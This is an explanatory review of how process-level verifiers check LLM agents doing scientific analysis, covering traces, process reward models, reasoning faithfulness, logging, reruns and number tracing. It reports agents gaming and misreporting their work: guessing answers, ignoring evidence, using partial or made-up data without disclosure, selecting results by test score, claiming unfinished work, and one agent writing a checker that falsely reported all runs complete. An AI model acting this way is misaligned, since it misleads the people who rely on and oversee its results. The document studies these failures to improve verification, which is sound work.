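# What process-level verifiers can and cannot check in LLM-driven scientific reasoning

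## What a process-level verifier is and what it looks at

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now carry out entire scientific analyses. Given a dataset and a question, a model loads the data, picks a statistical method, writes and runs the code, and states a conclusion. A process-level verifier automatically checks these steps as well as the final answer. Some verifiers are scripts that rerun the code, and others are second models that read and score the steps.

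### Steps and traces

Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs it in a loop. As Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tools, appends the results to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. One common version follows *ReAct* (2022), which introduced alternating written reasoning with actions. An action, such as running code, returns a result, but a written thought doesn't because it changes nothing outside the model.

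Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, turn this cycle into a definition. One step consists of the agent's written reasoning $z_t$, the action $a_t$ it takes (here, code that it writes for an interpreter to run) and the output $o_t$ it gets back. For a task $u$, the history before step $t$ is then

$$h_t = (u, z_0, a_0, o_0, z_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

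The trace is the full ordered record of the steps, including code, outputs and logs. *AdaPRA* (2026), on supervising data-science agents, similarly counts one turn (an action and its output) as one step.

In the mathematics research where step checking began, a step was a line of text. A step in data analysis also acts on the data, and the agent sees the state of the data only through the output that comes back. If a line of code fills a column with zeros and prints nothing, neither the agent nor anyone reading its prose will see the change.

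Suppose an agent is testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure. It has a table of 400 rows, with four measurements for each of 100 patients. Some patients took the drug and the others did not.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the table | 400 rows |
| 2 | Filters out unusable readings | Still 400 rows |
| 3 | Runs a t-test on all rows, drug against no drug | p = 0.017 |
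| 4 | Reports p = 0.017 | Nothing; this is text |
| 5 | Concludes that the drug works | Nothing; this is text |

A t-test checks whether two group averages differ by more than chance would explain. Here p = 0.017 means that, if the drug did nothing and the test's assumptions held, a difference at least this large would turn up about 17 times in 1,000. Most journals would accept that as a positive result. But the analysis is wrong because the test doesn't suit the table, even though the code runs, the table does have 400 rows, and the test does return 0.017.

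### From mathematics to science

The obvious way to check an agent is to compare its final answer with one already known to be right. A score based only on this comparison is called an outcome reward. It requires just a few characters of answer key per question.

Process-level checking developed in work on school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, done at DeepMind on grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The team trained one model on final answers alone and another on worked solutions. The two models had similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then checked solutions that had reached the right answer, and found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a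 good deal, and the 19.8% is an average of 7.9%, counting only mistakes both raters saw, and 31.7%, counting mistakes either one saw. In one of the faulty solutions, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the correct total of 12.

The same group trained models to do the checking. They trained an outcome-supervised reward model on labels for whether a solution's final answer was correct, and a process reward model (PRM) on human labels for the steps. In general, a PRM is a model trained to score each step.

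Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, applied the idea to harder problems at OpenAI. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a PRM was trained on these labels. When used to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each problem, the PRM chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat an outcome-trained model at every number of samples. The two large models had quite different training sets, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the PRM also did better when small models were trained on identical data. PRMs are now used well beyond mathematics. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list code, robotics and agents among the applications, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies step scoring to biological laboratory protocols.

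Mathematics was a favorable setting for this work. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking only the answers filters out much of the bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues expected more complex domains to lack answers that are easy to check.

Scientific questions often have no answer key to check outcomes against. The blood-pressure agent has none, because if someone already knew whether the drug worked, nobody would need the analysis. Outcome checks are still the better choice in some fields. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where engineers can measure a layout's power use and area directly, while judging each design decision would take a great deal of expertise. Their rule is to check outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and to check the process otherwise. Much of science lacks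 such a measure, so the rule favors checking the process there.

Even when there is an answer key, a right answer can come from a wrong method. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for this on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that earned credit came from what they call solution hacking, which means guessing, searching for or recalling an answer instead of deriving it. Their main mathematical example is not the most convincing, because the method gives a reliable answer. A model had to find six consecutive primes from their product, so it estimated the sixth root and searched nearby. That may avoid the skill the problem was written to test, but the answer is still correct because a number has only one prime factorisation. The physics cases are more worrying for anyone who wants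 to rely on the work, because 66% of the hacks there consisted of positing a formula and then fitting or checking it when the problem called for a derivation.

An automatic judge produced these rates. It agreed with experts on about three-quarters of 300 expert-labelled solutions. It caught 61% of the hacks the experts found, and the published figures imply that the experts had passed about a third of the solutions it flagged. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in the total, so the overall rates are probably about right even though individual verdicts are unreliable.

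With real data, the problem is that an agent may know the answer before it opens the file. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 questions about single-cell biology. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% with no data at all. In one run, the researchers had deleted the correct answer, the gene PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was not in the gene list, answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left", and got full marks.

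Zhang and Li then edited the data files in two ways, either removing the evidence for each answer or making it point to a different option. Only 41% of runs gave the right answer on the original data and responded properly to both edits. The test used only eighteen multiple-choice questions about known biology, which favour answering from memory. Memory does seem to be a large part of the cause of the failures. On ten of the tasks, replacing gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

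The explanation can also be wrong when the result is sound. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had agents work with a simulated light detector buried in ice and test whether photon arrival times distinguish muons from electrons. Three of the five agents that worked without hints measured the fraction of photons that arrived early in each event's own time span. At 10 metres this separated the particles well (0.92 for electrons, 0.69 for muons), and the agents explained that electrons give the sharper first burst of light. A fixed window of one nanosecond, applied to the same events, gives 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so muons actually give the sharper burst. None of the three ran that calculation. By 25 metres their own measure no longer separated the particles at all. Across all conditions and models, Eulig found a sound result with a wrong mechanism in 7 of 28 runs. Checking only the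 results against an answer key would have passed all seven, though this is a small sample from one task.

An outcome score also doesn't help locate the fault when the answer is wrong. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) observes that agents can repair systems they cannot explain, and argues that the final result does not reveal where the reasoning went wrong. In the largest survey of agent traces, covering more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, Ríos-García and colleagues report that agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of traces. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all now well behind the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflow tasks, some of which the agents completed reliably. Agents can therefore ignore evidence and still reach the right answer, and an outcome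 check misses these cases.

Zhang and Li prove that a verifier cannot establish from a trace alone that an agent's answer depended on the data. Suppose two agents produce the same trace and answer on some dataset, but only one would have changed its answer if the data had pointed the other way. A judge given only the original run receives identical input for both agents, so it must give them the same score. A verifier can still find bad steps in a trace, but testing whether the answer depended on the data requires changing the data and running the agent again.

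### Four kinds of check and what stands behind them

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) notes that much of the literature uses "verifier" as another name for a reward model. A broader sense that includes any kind of check is more useful here, because checks differ greatly in why anyone should believe their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks by whether a pass means that the claim is true and whether an agent could pass without establishing the claim. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) examines where the standard behind a verdict comes from. Most verifiers used on scientific work fall into four kinds.

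In the simplest check, the verifier reruns the agent's code on the same data and compares the outputs. The result does not depend on what any model believes, because the interpreter returns whatever the code computes. Yin accepts a rerun as independent evidence because its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the model under test. Yin also calls a recomputed reference "silver", a grade below gold, which is an answer known to be right. That seems fair, because a rerun shows that this code gives this number from this table, but the code may still compute the wrong thing.

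Many claims in a report don't come directly from code. A verifier can check these against their source, such as a table cell, the output of an earlier step or a passage in a cited article. Ding and colleagues rank this kind of check below executing code, because a conclusion can be wrong even when its citation is correct. In their example, a diagnosis cites a shadow that is present in a chest X-ray but names the wrong disease.

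Formal proof gives a verdict the strongest backing. A proof assistant such as Lean contains a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every line follows from fixed rules, so confident wording can't affect the result. Simpler rules work on the same principle, such as requiring both sides of an equation to have the same units. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the result of such a rule as "checked rather than predicted", in contrast to that of a PRM. Proof can also establish things that testing cannot. Yin observes that substituting a root into an equation confirms only that root, whereas a symbolic method can show that none are missing. The weak point is the translation of the scientific claim into a formal statement, which a language model now usually does. The kernel will accept a valid proof even if the formal statement doesn't match the claim.

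That leaves judgement by a model, either a PRM or a general LLM prompted to act as a judge. The basis for trusting its judgement is that it has agreed with human labels or known answers often enough in the past. A second LLM is less independent than it appears. Yin argues that although it is separate from the agent, it tends to make the same sorts of mistakes.

Trained step scorers are harder to place. Yin puts one of them, whose training labels came from matching steps against known answers, on the same level as checks against objective truth. Ding and colleagues put learned verifiers well below execution, because nothing guarantees their verdict on a new case. Ding and colleagues have the better of this. The known answers stood behind the training labels, and they are no longer there when the scorer meets a fresh analysis. (Yin demotes a fact-checking system for much the same reason.)

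LLM judges' scores also depend heavily on their instructions. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence but left their judges with the old answer key, a run that followed the new data only outscored one that ignored it about one time in ten. Telling the judges to grade the use of evidence instead raised the rate to more than seven in ten. Despite this unreliability, people still use models as judges because models can rate things that nobody has managed to write down as a rule or a test.

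One verifier may combine several kinds. DataPRM, the step scorer that Qiu and colleagues built, can run code of its own against the data before it gives a mark. Ding and colleagues accordingly advise grading each claim by the check it received, and not awarding one grade to a whole system. Applied to the blood-pressure analysis, that looks like this:

| Kind of check | What it can settle here | Result |
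|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code | Whether the code gives p = 0.017 from this table | It does |
| Tracing to the source | Whether the 0.017 in the report is the output of step 3 | It is |
| Proof or rule | Whether 0.017 follows from the test statistic by the test's formula | It does |
| Judgement by a model | Whether the analysis supports "the drug works" | Depends on the model |

Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim in a piece of work tends to make the interpretation beside it seem more credible. Here the number 0.017 has passed three solid checks, but the interpretation that "the drug works" has passed none of them.

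## Giving the verifier the full record of the work

Anyone setting up a verifier must first decide what it may see. Journal reviewers usually see the finished paper and sometimes the code. Suppose the agent in the blood-pressure example had first tested each of the four measurements separately, found nothing, and only then pooled all 400 rows to get p = 0.017. Its report and final script would look the same as if it had run a single test. A verifier would need a record of the four earlier tests to detect them.

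### What a usable record holds

A usable trace therefore covers more than the steps that led to the reported result. It should hold at least the items below. (A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so that a rerun repeats them.)

| What the trace holds | What a verifier can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | How many attempts lie behind the reported result |
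| The version of the code behind each run | Whether the method in the report produced the number in the report |
| Every access to a data file, with its time | Whether the agent looked at test data before settling on a method |
| Random seeds and settings | Whether an "average over ten seeds" really covers ten |
| Raw outputs, labelled by run | Which experiment a number came from |
| Results the agent discarded | Whether the report leaves out unfavourable findings |
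| The plan, saved before the first run | Whether the agent changed its aim after seeing results |

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes keeping all this in an append-only log, where software can add entries but can't alter old ones. If the agent drops a candidate result, revises a claim or changes its plan, the log keeps a record of the change. The system computes any summary from the log, so the summary never replaces the history.

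Agents don't reliably produce such records even on request. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, told agents in advance which records to hand in with their papers, such as a timestamped plan, training logs for each seed and a list of attempted work. Of 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records. But in a twelve-week experiment that Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

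Full records can be too large to check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic number checker over the same 135 submissions and finished checking 102. Sixteen exceeded the 10 GB storage limit, fifteen ran past the time limit because of very large result files, and two failed. A language model is even less likely to be able to read everything, so a trace needs to be indexed as well as complete.

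A log kept by the scaffold is more reliable than anything the agent writes about its own work. The scaffold already passes each of the agent's actions to a tool, so it can log every call without the agent's involvement.

### The agent's account of its own work

The easiest part of a trace to read is the agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and the text may not show how the agent reached its result, even if it appears to. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

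A common test plants a hint in the question, such as a suggestion of which option is right. If the hint changes the answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that when models trained to reason at length used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options cut accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever option the models had picked.

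Zaman and Srivastava object to these tests, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because a model with limited space to write may leave the hint out, which would make its reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair point about how to describe the model, but it matters less for verification, because in either case the verifier can't rely on the text to mention what influenced the answer.

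Faithfulness also varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that written reasoning influences the answer more in harder problems and in models trained specifically to reason, and calls faithfulness a "highly unstable transparency signal". In a scientific analysis, a long derivation probably depends on the written working. Deciding which of five results to report doesn't take a long calculation, so the text may reveal least about choices of this kind, which are the main ones an auditor wants to see.

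Agents' statements of what they will do are more dependable than their explanations of why. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) used software to read two models' free-form reasoning and found that the stated decision didn't match the action in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases. Most of these mismatches were errors by the software, which often picked up an option that the model had mentioned only in passing. When the models marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the mismatch rate fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

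An agent's final report leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, action logs and final reports in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one in eleven actions. Some omissions are harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But reports covered no more of the work in sessions that needed no human correction, so a reader can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work.

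Where the log and the agent's prose disagree, a verifier should rely on the log. But having the log isn't always enough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether agents' claims matched their logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the human reader accepted only 36. The sample wasn't representative of all claims, but the researchers thought the model's verdicts were too unreliable to draw any conclusions from.

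### Hidden choices in two automated researchers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for problems of this kind in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. Both systems date from 2025, and in these tests The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model several generations behind today's.

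The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts a row only if it meets several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" and "an even number of squares". The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from examples. Since the researchers controlled the rules, the difficulty and the errors in the data, they knew what an honest result could look like.

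They tested for four pitfalls, the first of which was choosing easy datasets. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, shown in random order under meaningless names. Beside each name was a supposed best previous score, which the researchers had set lower for harder datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of 945 runs, and in 79.6% when the scores were missing, so it wasn't favoring easy datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the scores were visible, compared with 18.0% when they weren't. These figures come from its written project ideas, only about a third of which named any datasets.

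To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would mean that it had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no leakage.

Five runs of The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data, and four of those reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, far above what was possible on the real test set. Agent Laboratory did this in two runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of its papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either. A reader of such a paper would see a method that beats the previous best by 20 points or more, but a verifier with the code could see that the program had never loaded the full dataset.

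To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more distinct shapes:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{I}(y_i=\hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, and $\mathbb{I}(y_i=\hat{y}_i)$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy uses the number of different colours instead. The researchers could make either score lower than the other by mislabelling rows with many shapes or rows with many colours, and then see whether a system reported only the better score.

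Neither system did so consistently. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering one. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures such as training loss instead. These methodological errors look like carelessness rather than an attempt to flatter the results.

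The last pitfall was selective reporting, which Luo and colleagues call post-hoc selection bias. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use a language model to choose which to pursue. Good practice is to choose by performance on training and validation data and to use the test set only once, at the end. If the system chooses by test score, that score no longer fairly estimates performance on new data.

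The leakage test would have missed this, because choosing the best of five equally good methods on 10,000 test items raises the reported accuracy by only about half a point. The researchers therefore tested the choice directly. They took five candidates from the logs of each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose as before. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

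| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of the shift might be reasonable caution, since a careful human would also worry about a method that does well in validation and badly on the test set. But caution doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 chose the weakest candidate half the time. The cause is the design of both systems, which show the test results to the model that makes the choice. Developers could keep the test results from influencing the choice by withholding them from that model.

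Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Schmidgall added that such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage. Oversight only helps if people can see what happened at each stage, and Shah's team asks for logs of what the system tried, what failed and what it reported.

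### Auditing with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the record helps an auditor. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each project by whether it had the flaw. In one condition the model received only the paper and the instructions, and in the other it also received the logs and the code.

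The table shows how the verifier's results changed when it got the full record. Recall is the share of flawed projects it caught, and false alarms are the share of sound projects it flagged. F1 combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1.

| Pitfall | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 |
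| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% | 0.48 → 0.75 |

With only the paper, the auditor was right about 50% of the time, which is chance level. Adding the logs and code helped with every pitfall, and most with data leakage.

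The leakage figure probably flatters the full record. Leakage hardly occurred naturally, so the researchers planted it by editing the code and the logs, and it's no surprise that an auditor had to read those to find it. The results for choice of datasets and selective reporting, flaws the systems did show on their own, are better evidence. Accuracy there rose by 15 and 16.5 points. Because the auditor always got the logs and the code together, the published comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. (Running the code adds something again. In the experiment with 936 agents, as Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports, it caught flaws that text-only AI reviewers had missed.)

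Even with the full record, this auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. Half the projects in the test were flawed. If only one in ten were, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. A newer model would presumably do better, but without the logs it still could not detect experiments that the paper leaves out.

### Newer agents on open research problems

*Into the Unknown*, posted in October 2026, tests much stronger agents. Lee and colleagues, led from Carnegie Mellon University, worked with current and former scientists at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, mostly their own, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also set conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with the original code and data, ample computing power and no time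 limit. The agents submitted a paper, their code and their logs, and a judge built on GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent never completed in 68. It also found that the agent had used held-out data during development in 23. A single violation was enough to fail a paper, but 104 would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6-Sol passed on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents never passed.

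GPT-6-Astra was thus both the judge and the winner. To check for favouritism, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It also put the OpenAI agents well ahead, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But it passed 12 of the 30, while the original judge had passed six. The figure of 114 therefore depends a good deal on the judge, although Claude still failed most of the sample. The scientists' reviews don't settle which judge was right, because the scientists read the papers and not the logs.

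Many of the faults that Alfaqeeh and colleagues report were mundane. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The researchers also checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 that lacked proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six had no source there. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. A verifier that only searched the files for each number would miss most of these errors, so raw outputs need labels that identify the run.

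*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two agent-written papers and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its case look better. Seven of the eleven people surveyed had expected it to cherry-pick its results. Two papers are too few to show how common such misrepresentation is.

The agents in *Into the Unknown* checked their own work, but usually not strictly enough. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from that program instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs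 complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

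## Checking that the code ran and the numbers came from it

A verifier with the full record can start with checks that need little scientific judgement. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code finishes without an error message | The computer could execute every line it reached | Anything the code computes |
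| A rerun gives the same output | This code and this data produce the output | The same mistake, repeated exactly |
| The output matches the reported number | The number in the report came from this run | The code may compute something other than what the text describes |
| The code does what the text says | The described method produced the number | The method may be a poor one |
| The result survives a probe written by the verifier | One particular fault is absent | Faults that no probe looks for |

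### Code that runs and gives a wrong result

An interpreter stops with an error message when it reaches a line it can't execute, such as one that misspells a column name. A program that finishes can still contain silent errors, which are mistakes that give a wrong result without an error message.

Suppose the blood-pressure readings are in one file and the list of who took the drug is in another. The agent joins them with pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables:

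```python
readings = pd.read_csv("readings.csv")   # 400 rows, 100 patients
patients = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")   # 100 rows: who took the drug
data = readings.merge(patients, on="patient_id")
drug = data.loc[data["took_drug"] == 1, "pressure"]
rest = data.loc[data["took_drug"] == 0, "pressure"]
print(ttest_ind(drug, rest).pvalue)
```

By default, `merge` keeps only the rows whose patient number appears in both files. One of the three clinics wrote its patient numbers as "B-17" in one file and "b-17" in the other, so none of its 34 patients match. The join drops their 136 readings, about a third of the data, and the program prints a p-value based on the other 264. The program gives no warning because this kind of join is supposed to drop unmatched rows. One line after the join, `assert len(data) == len(readings)`, would have stopped the program. It is just as easy to duplicate readings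 by mistake, which happens if a patient appears twice in the second file.

Agents also make odder mistakes, such as treating real error messages as data. *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, reports a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote research papers in 35 laboratories run by humans. At one point, according to Maier, the agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A model provider returns such an error when it receives too many requests, so the graph showed refused requests, not a change in the models.

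Automated checks can miss a silent error when they share the assumption that caused it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes studies that a Claude agent designed and ran under one person's direction. One study audited the wrong program for 384 readings. The automated checks required the code to be identical in every experimental condition, and it was, because every condition showed the same wrong program.

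### Running the code again

A rerun that gives the same output rules out invented results and files edited by hand, but not silent errors. The join above, for example, drops the same 136 readings every time. With a fixed random seed, the rerun also reproduces any result that the first run got by chance.

The verifier also has to check that the program computes its result instead of reading it from a file. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), He, Liu and Chen accepted published research code for testing only if it reproduced a reported value without reading that value. Two of six candidates qualified. The others missed the expected range, needed hardware the team didn't have, ran too long or lacked a suitable licence.

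Some audits start from saved outputs instead of the code. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, and Maier reports that they reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that the agents summarised their files correctly, but not that the experiments behind the files ran as described.

A failed rerun is harder to interpret than a successful one. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study by SAI Labs of 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. AI agents extracted the main claims, downloaded the supporting materials and reran experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Missing files and limited computing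 power could account for many of the failures, so these figures don't show how many papers were wrong.

### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

The next check compares the number in the report with the output. Searching the agent's files for the reported value automates this check, but misses most unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried it on numbers they had labelled by hand, the search accepted between 87% and 95% of those that lacked proper support. An agent's files hold so many values that almost any number appears somewhere. In one test, they altered reported numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

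The misplaced values included standard deviations reported as means, baseline scores credited to the new method, and single-seed results presented as averages over several seeds. The verifier therefore has to identify the run and the quantity that each number belongs to. This link between a statement and its source is called grounding.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that does this by fixed rules, without a language model. For each reported number, it finds every entry in the result files that has the same value after rounding. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the entry's label and file path. Suppose the passage in the paper has $n$ different words, $m$ of them also appear in the label or path, and the two together contain $u$ different words. The entry's score is then

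$$\text{score}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{u\,n}}.$$

The score is high when the label shares many words with the passage and contains few others. The checker then repeats the search with ten false values close to the reported one. For a reported 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if the reported value's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten false values.

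One paper in the sample reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This match scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another claim gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The checker did not certify the number, and the human annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

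The checker certified 85 of 211 labelled numbers, and humans could trace 78 of those 85. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number is traceable, but the checker finds only about a third of the traceable numbers, so a missing certificate isn't good evidence that a number is untraceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. On the part of the sample not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend certifying numbers by rule where possible and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

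The researchers then ran the checker on 99 papers by nine agents. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, even though the benchmark's LLM judge rated the integrity of its papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. For each paper, the judge applied only two or three criteria about where the numbers came from. Claude Opus 5.5's papers may have rated highly because their headline numbers were correct and only their other numbers were hard to trace, but the researchers haven't confirmed this.

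Recording each number's source when the agent writes the number down avoids most of this guesswork. *A Society of AI Scientists* did this in its ledger of 1.92 million numbers.

If no output files exist, a verifier can still test whether the reported numbers are possible. The GRIM test looks for impossible averages. If 25 people each give a whole-number answer, their average can be 3.44 (86 divided by 25) or 3.48 (87 divided by 25), but not 3.47. Statcheck recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. These tests catch numbers that contradict each other, but they can't detect a consistent set of numbers that came from the wrong experiment.

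### Comparing the code with the text

A number can come from the right run even if that run didn't use the method the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that looks for such mismatches. ReAgent first lists the paper's claims, with the dataset, settings, metric and result for each. It then finds the code for each claim and looks for differences, such as a missing component or a result typed directly into a script.

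In the second stage, one agent plans which experiments to run and another runs them. The second agent may fix a file path or a software setting, but it may not change the method. ReAgent labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

The researchers tested ReAgent on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published AI models. They could not audit 92 of the 188 projects, 79 of them because data or model files were unavailable. They audited the remaining 96 by hand, with Claude models suggesting possible faults.

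In 28 of the projects, the code did not match the paper. In ten, the main algorithm differed substantially from the description, and seven leaked test data or answers into the method. One paper attributed its lower error to a new kind of input feature, but the code used a different technique. The code still ran, so a check that only executed it could have missed the mismatch.

Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 projects. In eight of those 33, the code didn't match the paper's description of it. An auditor that only reran the code would have passed all eight, but ReAgent's reading stage caught seven.

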